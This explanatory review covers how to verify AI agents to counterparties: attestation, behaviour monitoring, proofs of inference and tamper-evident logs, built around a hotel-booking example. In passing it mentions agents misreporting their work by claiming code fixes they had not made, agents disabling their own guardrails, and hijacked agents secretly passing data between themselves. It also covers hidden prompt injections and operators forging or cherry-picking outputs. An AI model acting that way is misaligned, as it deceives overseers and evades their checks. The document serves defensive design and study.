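In Omega's protocol a user checks a machine. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent each need to check the other. *InterSAGE*, a design for such encounters, gives every agent an identity card that a registry signs. The card covers the agent's developer, code, operator and setting, along with the most it may ever be permitted to do. A separate trusted component, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. In the procedure that Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, call mutual attestation:

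1. The traveller's kernel looks up both agents' cards and checks that the registry signed them and that neither has expired or been revoked.
2. It creates a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends both to the hotel's kernel.
3. The hotel's kernel checks the signature against the key on the traveller's card. It then signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
4. The traveller's kernel checks the hotel's signature in the same way.
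5. The session's permissions are those that appear on both cards, and the hotel's own policy can narrow them further.
6. Each kernel issues a token with those permissions and a secret that both sides compute from the numbers and signatures they exchanged.

In the exchange as described, each side signs a number it chose itself, although the usual practice is to sign the number the other side chose. Someone who recorded the hotel's reply to one customer could therefore replay it to another within the 60 seconds. Unless another layer encrypts the connection, they could also compute the shared secret, because everything that goes into it crosses the network. Signing the other side's number would stop the replay, and an ordinary encrypted key exchange would protect the secret.

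The permission rule could also block a booking. If the traveller's agent may only make payments and the hotel's agent may only reserve rooms, their cards have no permission in common, so the session allows neither action.

InterSAGE's procedure is also closer to mutual authentication than to attestation in the strict sense. The registry checks the hash of an agent's code when it issues the card, so the card records the code the operator registered, which may not match what the agent is running now. Storing the key in a hardware enclave is optional.

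Combining the two designs would fix this. Each machine would put the other's random number and the hash of its own public key into a report signed by its hardware, as Omega's machine already does for a user. Each agent would then know what software the other had loaded and that the holder of the key was running it. Neither paper tests this combination. Omega's tests cover users attesting a platform, and Zou and colleagues leave benchmarks and full proofs to later work.

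### Attesting to behaviour

An agent running exactly the approved software can still cause harm, for example after reading a hidden instruction in a hotel review. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AEGIS, a system that checks what an agent does. AEGIS is for supercomputers shared by many research groups, where an agent working for one group could be tricked into leaking another's data.

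Each agent gets a profile for its task, which lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template for a common kind of job, or have a language model infer one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job, so an attacker cannot swap in a looser one.

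A probe in each computer's operating system records the files, connections and programs that an agent uses. Every second it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The response to a violation ranges from slowing the agent down to ending its job and cancelling its credentials. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, because two hijacked agents might be passing data this way.

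Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real machine by running four kinds of attack three times each. It detected all twelve attacks. Detection took about half a second, mainly because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That would be a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but 519 bytes could hold 32 credit card numbers, so a hotel would need to block forbidden actions before they happen.

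In the other tests, the researchers replayed four scripted attacks, removing one check at a time. AEGIS missed one attack when they removed limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, comparison across agents, or the list of known malicious phrases. With only rules about file locations, it missed all four. The phrase list is off by default, so the standard configuration would have caught three.

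Six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total produced no false alarms. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action. The evaluation also doesn't compare the three ways of writing a profile, although Li and colleagues worry most about bad profiles. If a profile omits a forbidden action, AEGIS treats that action as allowed. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the profile when the stakes are high.

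AEGIS has no hardware backing for its reports, so it relies on the operating system, the probe and the job scheduler being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption when one institution runs the supercomputer and wants to catch hijacked agents. In the hotel case, the booking platform controls all three and could sign a false report about its own agent.

The natural remedy is to attest the program that enforces the rules. Omega is designed to check each tool call against a policy inside the attested machine and to include the policy's hash in its attestation report. In its tests, five types of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them. However, the tests used policies written to match these attacks, and for one type the protection came from asking the user to confirm. Even so, the approach suits the hotel case, because the hotel could verify that the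 traveller's agent was running under a rule that allowed it to book only refundable rooms.

### Trust moves to whoever makes the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in a chip maker or cloud provider. With AMD's system, a verifier has to trust that AMD built the chip without a back door, keeps its root keys safe and writes sound firmware. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one". They note that researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of an early generation of these chips, which let them forge attestation reports.

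*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises a harder objection. A manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could give customers validly signed attestations for a fake environment, and nothing in the protocol would prevent it.

Jin and colleagues reply that a developer who already runs an agent on Amazon's cloud relies on Amazon anyway, so using its attestation adds no new party. That helps the developer more than the traveller, who never chose Amazon. With Nitro Enclaves, the company that vouches for the machine also owns it, whereas with Intel or AMD chips these are at least separate companies. For a 380-dollar booking, the objection matters little, because a chip maker would gain almost nothing from cheating and would risk its whole business. Two governments whose agents negotiate with each other have much more reason to worry, especially if the chips come from one of their countries.

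### Physical access

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections by placing a device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail did this with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can produce convincing reports about software that isn't running. The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's attestation, which depends on the processor's. DDRop, a 2026 attack, also made it possible to forge attestations on one of Intel's systems, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

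Intel and AMD both responded that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. They didn't plan to issue fixes for TEE.fail either, SC Media reported. Their position is consistent with what they promise. AMD's design, for example, is meant to protect against a cloud company that misuses its control of the machine's software, but it assumes the company won't tamper with the hardware, as Asad and colleagues explain. When researchers found a flaw in AMD's system that could be exploited through software alone, AMD treated it as a vulnerability and released firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

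The vendors' position is still a problem for the traveller, who may want to check the very party that has physical access to the machine. A valid attestation is strong evidence if the booking platform rents a machine in a large cloud provider's data centre, where the platform's staff cannot touch the hardware. It is much weaker evidence against a determined cheat if the machine is in the platform's own office.

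In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers a hardware fix unlikely soon and proposes proving who manages the machine instead. A cloud provider records the unique identifier of every processor it owns and signs a certificate for each. The attestation already includes the processor's identifier, so the verifier checks that it matches the certificate. A cheat who combines the provider's public certificate with an attestation from a machine at home would fail this check. The extra step took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. Intel has proposed something similar for its own processors, and AMD offers a version for registered cloud providers.

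This defence works only if the organisation guards its machines well, and it excludes anyone who runs an agent at home. It also brings back the need for the verifier to know which organisations to trust.

Knowing where a machine is also matters because an attacker could redirect a connection meant for an attested machine to a compromised one without the client noticing. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found this and tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, none of which prevented it, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. Sakurai suggests that checking which organisation manages the machine would also help prevent such redirection.

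### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only what the hardware or a trusted program hashed, and an agent usually includes more than that. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer's agent loads after the measurement, so the hotel could instruct its agent to describe every rate as refundable and all its proofs would stay valid. An agent that can run commands might switch off the guardrail from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as instructions for the model, and no executable code.

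Omega measures these parts too, but someone who cannot read a secret instruction cannot learn what it says from its hash. The hash is useful mainly for comparison. If an auditor has reviewed the hotel's instructions and published their hash, or if other travellers have had good experiences with an agent that has the same hash, the traveller's agent can confirm that it is dealing with the same version. Asad and colleagues point out that a measurement "is identity, not behavior". A hash identifies a program just as reliably when the program has a back door.

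The model may also run somewhere else. Jin and colleagues' experiments called every model over an outside interface, including Llama Guard 3, which screened the content. The attestation proved that the published code sent each message out for screening and used the answer that came back. If the outside service had run a weaker filter, or answered "safe" every time, the proofs would have looked the same. The measured code can check that it is connected to the genuine service, but the verifier still has to decide whether to trust that service.

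Omega avoids the problem by running the model inside the attested system, which requires the model's weights. A hotel whose agent uses a closed model would also need attestation from the model's owner, or some other proof of what the owner's service returned.

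## Prototypes: proving where a single output came from

*VET Your Agent* observes that many agents run only a little code themselves and get the model and the tools as outside services, so their operators cannot attest the model. Whoever hosts that code sits between the model and everyone else. Besides changing the price in a reply, the booking platform could send the traveller's request to a cheaper model, or ask the model ten times and forward the answer it prefers.

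If the model's owner signed every reply, checking the signature would reveal that the price had been edited. VET is a framework for proving where an output came from when the owner doesn't sign replies.

### An identity document with a verifier for each part

VET defines an agent as a language model, called the core, plus a set of tools. The core takes the record of the run so far and returns text and a list of tool calls. The host makes the calls, adds the results to the record and passes the updated record back to the core. An output is authentic if it appears in the record of a genuine run, either as text or as something the core sent to a tool.

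The agent identity document lists every part of the agent together with the method for checking it. The paper's sample, for a trading agent, contains roughly this:

| Part | Description | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | GPT-4o at OpenAI's web address, with hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies | A notarised transcript, with the notary's public key |
| Price feed | The address of a price service, with the same two hashes | Agreement among a committee of seven members |

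The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so an agent loses its reputation when its model changes. The same happens when an identifier is the hash of a key and the agent has to replace a stolen key.

VET's main theorem is that sound proofs of the parts give a sound proof of the whole. The argument is short:

1. The verifier checks the proof for every step, and checks that the steps fit together, so that the tool result the core received is the one the tool returned.
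2. Suppose the host gets the verifier to accept a false output. The steps fit together, so at least one of them must be false.
3. That step has a proof that passes, so the host has forged a proof for one part, which soundness rules out.
4. A run has a limited number of steps, so the tiny chances of a forgery at each step still add up to a tiny chance.

The theorem covers only attackers that every part can withstand. If someone could bribe the price committee, a perfect proof of the core would not protect the trade.

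### Notarised web transcripts

An encrypted web connection doesn't by itself let one end prove to an outsider what the other end sent. Both ends hold the same keys for the session, so the host could write a reply and encrypt it exactly as the model service would have. A notarised transcript, which VET calls a Web Proof, prevents this by giving a third party, the notary, a share in the host's side of the connection. In the hotel case it works like this:

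1. The platform opens a connection to the model service together with the notary. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. Neither can complete the session alone.
2. The platform sends the request, with the hotel's instructions and its secret access key for the service. Only the platform can read the exchange.
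3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The platform gives the traveller's agent the signed commitment and reveals only some of the exchange, such as the offer.
5. The traveller's agent checks the notary's signature and the service's address. It also checks that the request and the reply fit the code whose hashes are in the identity document.

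The model service needs no changes. The weak point is step 4, where a platform that hides the hotel's instructions could add a line telling the model to call every rate refundable, unless the identity document contains a hash of the instructions and the platform proves that they match the hash.

Another method avoids the joint computation, and so takes less computing, by sending the traffic through a small proxy program in a trusted execution environment. The proxy makes the call and attests to what passed through. However, it handles everything in plain text, so a hardware flaw could leak the hotel's instructions and access key. Such a flaw could also allow forgeries. VET recommends the proxy for public data such as prices.

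The paper timed both methods on short messages of 500 bytes with replies of about 1,000 bytes:

| Model | Direct call | Proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

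According to the paper, a notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. That holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceeded it, and the smallest took almost eight times as long. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the transcript keeps growing. Summarising older messages would slow that growth. The researchers' self-hosted notary also limited each connection to 64 KB in each direction, around 16,000 tokens of English, which an agent could reach by reading a few web pages.

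### A trading agent, and what its proofs leave open

The paper's case study, VeriTrade, is an agent that trades on a cryptocurrency exchange and attaches a proof to each decision. It fetches prices and market sentiment through the proxy because these are public. It notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the decisions, because those calls carry a secret key and may include private instructions. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds through the proxy, a difference that hardly matters to an agent that trades at intervals. The case study shows that one identity document can combine two kinds of proof. It measures speed but doesn't test the agent against anyone trying to cheat it.

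Even with a valid proof, the host can hold back offers, delay them, or choose among them. If the model would quote a non-refundable rate one time in ten, the host could rerun it until it did, which would take ten attempts on average, and forward that offer with a genuine proof.

It could also resend last week's offer, since the proofs don't guarantee that an output is recent. As with attestation, including a new random number in each request would prevent this.

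The notary is another point of failure. If it colludes with the platform or loses its key, someone could certify a conversation that never happened. Several notaries could share the role, or the notary could run in a trusted execution environment. Running it there lengthened a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

VET also assumes that the model provider is honest. The transcript shows that a reply came from OpenAI's address, but OpenAI could have used a smaller model than the one the hotel paid for.

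### Proving the model's computation

A cryptographic proof of inference (the computation that turns a prompt into a reply) removes the need to trust the model service. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. With each reply, it proves that those weights produce that reply from the given prompt. Anyone could check this by rerunning the model if the provider published the weights, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out, but companies with closed models won't do that. A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that the claim is true without revealing the weights or anything else.

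The verifier checks the computation at random points instead of repeating it. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If the provider claims that A times B equals C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems build on this idea and require the provider to commit to all its intermediate numbers before it learns the random ones, so it can't adjust them to pass the check.

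Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives three reasons why this is so expensive for language models:

- **Exactness.** Models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round. The rounding varies with the hardware and with how requests are grouped, and one changed token changes everything after it. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model to whole numbers and serve that version to customers.
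- **Wrap-around.** Fast proof systems do arithmetic that starts again from zero at some prime number, like the hours on a clock. For Sable that number is about 2.1 billion, and single sums inside the model can reach about a billion. The proof must show at every step that nothing wrapped around, or a cheat could pass off a wrong result as a right one.
- **Size.** Running a text of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, produces about 600 billion numbers to commit to. It also takes about 700 billion table lookups, which handle steps such as rounding.

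Progress has nevertheless been fast. According to *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), zkLLM, an early system, took 803 seconds to prove one reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) got the time for GPT-2, a small 2019 model, below 25 seconds. By November 2026, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. These proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

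The largest model handled so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that handles it. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary inference. This ratio isn't directly comparable with Sable's figure, because Solberg measured against an engine that runs the whole-number model.

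FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. Sable's proof covers every token of a reply, the point where the reply stops, and the random choices used to generate it. FlashProve checks a single token by default, and its optional check of every token applies a looser standard. Solberg, who is promoting a rival system, also points out that FlashProve's check accepts a reply that has been cut short as if it were complete. For example, a hotel's reply of "refundable, less a 100-dollar fee" could be cut to "refundable" and still pass.

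Sable also stops the platform from running a prompt ten times and picking the reply it likes. The model's random choices come from a number that the customer supplies, so the same prompt always gives the same reply. The platform could get a different reply only by changing the prompt, which the proof also fixes.

A 6.4-cent proof adds almost nothing to the price of a 380-dollar room. A minute and a half is too long to wait for each message, but the hotel could send the offer at once and the proof before the traveller pays. The bigger obstacle is the switch to whole numbers, which changes the model's output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

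Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A provider therefore can't use FlashProve to prove replies it has already served in the usual way, and a mismatch isn't evidence of fraud. Anthropic hasn't announced any use of FlashProve in its own products.

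### Proving a random sample of the work

Another way to reduce the proving work is to prove only part of the computation, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this to ordinary floating-point inference, allowing a small rounding error at each step. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the verifier samples *k* pieces, the chance of missing all the bad parts is (1 − σ)^*k*.

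If half the work is bad, ten samples would miss it less than once in a thousand times. Song uses 105 because a hash of the provider's commitment picks the samples, so a cheating provider could keep making new commitments until the samples happened to look clean. With 105 samples, the chance of a miss is 2^−105, so even after 2^64 attempts the provider's chance of success stays below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

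With the default 105 samples, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a smaller model, makes nearly all the work incorrect. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would take 691 samples. The prototype has proved replies only for small models, and took 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) used proofs of sampled layers on a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run.

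The version that needs the least computation uses no heavy cryptography. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the numbers inside a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one random path. The verifier checks them in 12 milliseconds, but one check doesn't cover any number off that path.

### Testing a provider from outside

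Customers whose provider offers no proofs can only test its replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the main testing methods on quantised models, which store their weights less precisely and are a common way for providers to save money.

Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when telling quantised models from the originals. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for telling unrelated models apart. Asking the model what it was did not help either, because it gave its family name but rarely its size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make it claim to be another model. Quantised and original models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, and a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

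Cai and colleagues also compared large samples of replies statistically. When only 20% of replies came from the quantised model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one. The probabilities that a model gives to each token are much more revealing, but four of the eleven providers they surveyed didn't publish them. The customer also needs a trusted copy of the model to check the probabilities against.

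Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider secretly uses another model for some replies. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When 10% of replies came from that release, the test detected it with 200 requests 33% of the time on one set of prompts and 69% on another. With 400 requests, the rates rose to 62% and 93%. For one deployment, though, the rate never exceeded 7%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Cai and colleagues, because a different release probably writes less like the original than a quantised copy does.

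SVIP requires more of the provider but lets the customer check each request. The provider runs the model's internal values for the prompt through a small extra network and returns the result, about 4 KB. The customer checks it with a second network, trained to work only with values from the right model. In tests with models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly rejected under 5% of honest results, accepted under 3% of results from smaller models, and took less than a hundredth of a second.

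With 30 requests, both kinds of error fall below one in 100,000, assuming a dishonest provider cheats on every request. At these rates, a provider that cheated on a fifth of requests would pass about 78% of checks, compared with about 96% for an honest one, so catching it would take more requests.

SVIP also needs a secret that the provider doesn't know. Without one, an attacker fooled the check 99.9% of the time by making up the returned values, so a trusted platform has to give customers secrets and keep changing them. The substitute models in the tests had at most 7 billion parameters, which makes them easier to spot than a quantised copy. The check uses the values for the prompt, so it shows that the right model processed the request but not that the same model wrote the reply.

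The remaining option is to rerun some of the work. With TOPLOC, the provider returns compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, and a verifier who has the model recomputes them to check that they match. Verde has several parties run the same task and settles disagreements by rerunning the disputed part. This works if at least one party is honest. Song notes that checks like TOPLOC need the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have.

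All these tests help the hotel more than the traveller. The hotel sends its model provider thousands of requests and can look for patterns, while the traveller's agent has only one offer to judge.

| Method | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust | Cost | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notarised transcript | This service sent this reply to this request | The notary and the model service | 1.2 to 1.8 times a direct call at first, 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd message | Whatever the host withholds; the notary reads nothing |
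| Proxy in a trusted execution environment | The same | The hardware maker and the model service | Up to about 20% more time | Whatever the host withholds, if the hardware is secure |
| Sable | The committed model produced the whole reply | Nobody, if the software is correct | 41 to 50 times the computation | Nothing reliably, so it suits open models |
| FlashProve | One token, by default, fits the committed model | Nobody, if the software is correct | 72 to 94 times the computation | The weights |
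| FlashProve-Next | More than half of the work followed the committed model | Nobody, if the software is correct | 450 seconds for a very small model | The weights and hidden instructions |
| SVIP | The named model read the prompt | The platform that trains the check | Under 0.01 seconds | The customer's secret; the model must be open |
| Fingerprints and reruns | The reply roughly fits the named model | Nobody, if the verifier reruns the work itself | Some of the computation again | Nothing from whoever reruns it |
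| Statistical tests | The provider's replies as a whole look right | Whoever supplies the reference copy | Hundreds of requests | The provider's weights and set-up |

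## Log designs: records that a counterparty can check

A notarised transcript or a proof of inference covers one message, but most disputes are about a series of them. Suppose the hotel's agent offers a room for 3 March at 380 dollars, refundable until noon that day, and the traveller's agent accepts. The traveller's agent cancels at ten that morning, but the hotel keeps the money, claiming that the rate was non-refundable and that no cancellation arrived before noon. To settle the dispute, the two sides need a record of who sent what, when and with what authority, and it has to convince somebody who trusts neither company.

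### What an entry should hold

A useful log entry for the booking would contain at least the following:

| Field | In the hotel case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A refundable room on 3 March for under 400 dollars | What the traveller wanted |
| Authority | The delegation token, with its limit and expiry date | Whether the agent could commit the money |
| Policy applied | "Refundable rooms only", with the version of the rule | Why the software allowed the step |
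| Tool call | The call to the hotel's booking service, with its exact inputs | What the agent did |
| Result | Confirmed, 380 dollars, refundable until noon | What came back |
| Time | 1 March, 18:04 | Which limits and rules applied |
| Parent agent | The agent that started the subagent making the booking | Who handed over the task |

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines four types of record. Interaction records hold exchanges between a person and an agent, such as prompts, approvals and refusals. Action records describe a call at the point where it took effect. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits. Authorisation transition records capture each change in what an agent may do. Every record includes an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event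 that led to it, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the user's original prompt.

Ordinary logs usually have nothing like the transition records. In the earlier purchasing example, the company corrected the agent's limit from 20,000 dollars to 10,000 while the agent was still negotiating. A payment log would show only that a deal closed, but the ordered list of changes would show that the limit had fallen to 10,000 before then.

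A log should also record refusals, because a list of completed actions cannot show whether a control ever blocked an action. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a product that sits between agents and the services they call and records each approval and refusal, along with the policy behind it and the person and agent involved.

### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

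In the simplest design, the agent keeps its own log. But a language model can be wrong about its own work, like the agents that claimed to have fixed code when they hadn't. Having ordinary code outside the model write the log avoids that kind of mistake, but the operator controls that code too. An operator who expects a dispute can delete an entry, rewrite the rest and sign the new version with the same key.

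*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares a log that an agent writes and signs itself to one that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight recorder is better evidence because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The signature on an agent's log also doesn't show what software was using the key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want each party to record its own side. The hotel's booking system would record the request as it arrived, whatever the traveller's agent claims to have sent. The two companies would have to tell the same lie for a false event to look true in both sets of records. Their interests are opposed in a refund dispute, so agreement between their records is better evidence than either company's signature.

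Separate records help only if neither company can quietly change its own after the dispute begins.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If the hotel changes entry 3 in a chain of eight, the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches. Correcting entry 4 changes its own hash, so the hotel must also correct entry 5, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier entry. If nobody kept it, the hotel can quickly recompute the whole chain.

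A hash chain is slow to check. To show that a booking is halfway along a chain of a million entries, the hotel has to supply about 500,000 later hashes, which take up 16 MB at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the evidence far shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains. With eight entries it looks like this, where H1–4 means the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

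| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose entry 3 is the hotel's offer, and the traveller's agent has the offer and the root. To prove that the offer is in the log, the hotel sends three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The traveller's agent then does the following:

1. It hashes the offer to get H3.
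2. It hashes H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
3. It hashes H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
4. It hashes H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the root.

The three hashes take up 96 bytes and reveal nothing readable about the other seven entries, which may concern other guests. A different offer would fail the check, because nobody can construct a second text with the same hash.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log of about a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

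Verification works only if the verifier has the right root. The log's operator therefore regularly publishes a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the root, the number of entries and the time. An inclusion proof and a checkpoint together form a receipt that the traveller's agent can keep and show to anyone.

### Catching a rewritten past

Each time the log grows, the verifier receives a new checkpoint with a different root. A consistency proof lets the verifier check whether the root changed because the operator added entries or because it altered old ones.

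Suppose the traveller's agent kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. The root at that time was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies three hashes: H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The agent makes two calculations from them:

- It hashes H1–4 with H5–6. The result has to equal the old root.
- It hashes H5–6 with H7–8, then hashes H1–4 with that result. This has to equal the new root.

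If the operator has meanwhile changed entry 3 from "refundable" to "non-refundable", H1–4 is different in the new tree. The original H1–4 passes only the first calculation and the altered one passes only the second, so no value passes both. In a log of a million entries the proof is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, so an agent can check every new checkpoint with very little data and computation.

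The operator can still keep two complete histories and show one to the traveller and the other to the traveller's bank. Each would pass every check by itself. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries and different roots would expose the operator, but only if the traveller and the bank compared them.

A witness does this comparison for everyone. It keeps the last checkpoint it accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and countersigns only if the proof holds. Verifiers reject any checkpoint without the witness's signature. In the Traefik Labs product, the witness receives checkpoints and proofs but no requests or log contents, and a customer can put it under the control of an auditor or a separate risk team. Help Net Security's report is based on the company's announcement, so it is evidence that vendors now sell this design, but not of how it performs in a dispute.

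A single witness could be bribed or could sign carelessly, so verifiers can require signatures from several. If they require four signatures from a group of five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to sign both of two conflicting histories for verifiers to accept each one. If they required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. However, under the stricter rule, the log could not issue acceptable checkpoints while two witnesses were offline.

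### Events that nobody logged

These proofs cover only events that were logged. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, but there is no equally short proof of absence for a log that keeps entries in order of arrival. A verifier would have to read the whole log to confirm that an entry is missing, and the event may still have happened without being logged.

If each agent numbers its records in sequence, a missing number shows that somebody removed a record. Numbering doesn't reveal actions that an agent never recorded, because they leave no gap.

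A better remedy is to make the record a condition of the action. The hotel's booking service could refuse any request that arrives without a receipt from the log, so an unlogged booking would fail. This works for actions that pass through a party with a reason to insist on the receipt. It does not help with a phone call between two dishonest operators, or with a service that keeps no record of what it did. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record, or of operators colluding in every role.

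Logs also depend on somebody reading them. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a transparency log for the registration of agents, in which a peer can check the receipt for a name. A hotel could watch such a log for agents it didn't set up that are registered under its domain. If it doesn't, a fraudulent registration can go unnoticed for months, even if the log works correctly.

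### The refund dispute, with a shared log

Under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, the shared rules of a booking platform could require every member to sign the record of its own agent's steps and commit the record's hash to a log that all members share. Each company would keep the contents. The booking then goes like this:

1. The traveller's agent signs its request.
2. The hotel's agent signs its offer, which includes the hash of the request.
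3. The traveller's agent signs its acceptance, which includes the hash of the offer.
4. The hotel's agent signs a confirmation, which includes the hash of the acceptance.

At each step, the sender and receiver both commit the message's hash to the log and keep the receipt. Because every message includes the previous message's hash, the hotel cannot later pair the traveller's acceptance with a different offer.

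The protection against lying varies with the lie:

| The lie | What remains provable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel changes its copy of the offer to "non-refundable" | The original terms, since the traveller's copy has the hotel's signature and matches the logged hash | Nothing that matters here |
| The hotel never logs its offer | The same terms, from the traveller's signed copy | When the hotel sent it, beyond the time at which the traveller logged it |
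| The traveller invents a better offer | That the hotel's key never signed it | Whether the hotel made an unsigned promise |
| The traveller cancels at two and claims it was ten | That the log held no cancellation before noon | Whether the traveller sent one without logging it |
| The hotel records that it kept a room free | That the hotel made this statement, and by when | Whether the room was free |

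The signatures are almost enough on their own to settle the first three rows. The log mainly adds evidence of when a record existed. A receipt shows that a record existed by a certain time, so the hotel cannot use the log to make a record appear older than the first checkpoint that includes it. The hotel could still write a record on 5 March and date it 1 March, but the log would show only that the record existed by 5 March.

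Time also matters if a thief steals the hotel's key. When the hotel notices, it revokes the key and logs the revocation. An offer logged before the revocation might be genuine or forged, but the hotel can disown any offer that first appears in the log afterwards. Without the log, the thief could keep signing offers backdated to before the revocation.

The cancellation is harder to settle. The traveller's agent can sign it at ten, log the hash and hold a receipt proving that the message existed two hours before the deadline, but the hotel can still say it never arrived. No signature from the traveller can disprove this, and the hotel has no reason to sign an acknowledgement that will cost it 380 dollars. The members could agree to make the log the place of delivery, so that a cancellation takes effect when the log issues a receipt. The log would then have to store the message itself, encrypted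 for the hotel, because the hotel could not recover the message from its hash.

Whoever runs the shared log could also refuse entries. A platform that favours the hotel might reject the traveller's cancellation and blame a technical fault. Witnesses would not notice, since they check only what the log contains. Sending the same hash to two logs run by different companies makes it much harder to suppress a record.

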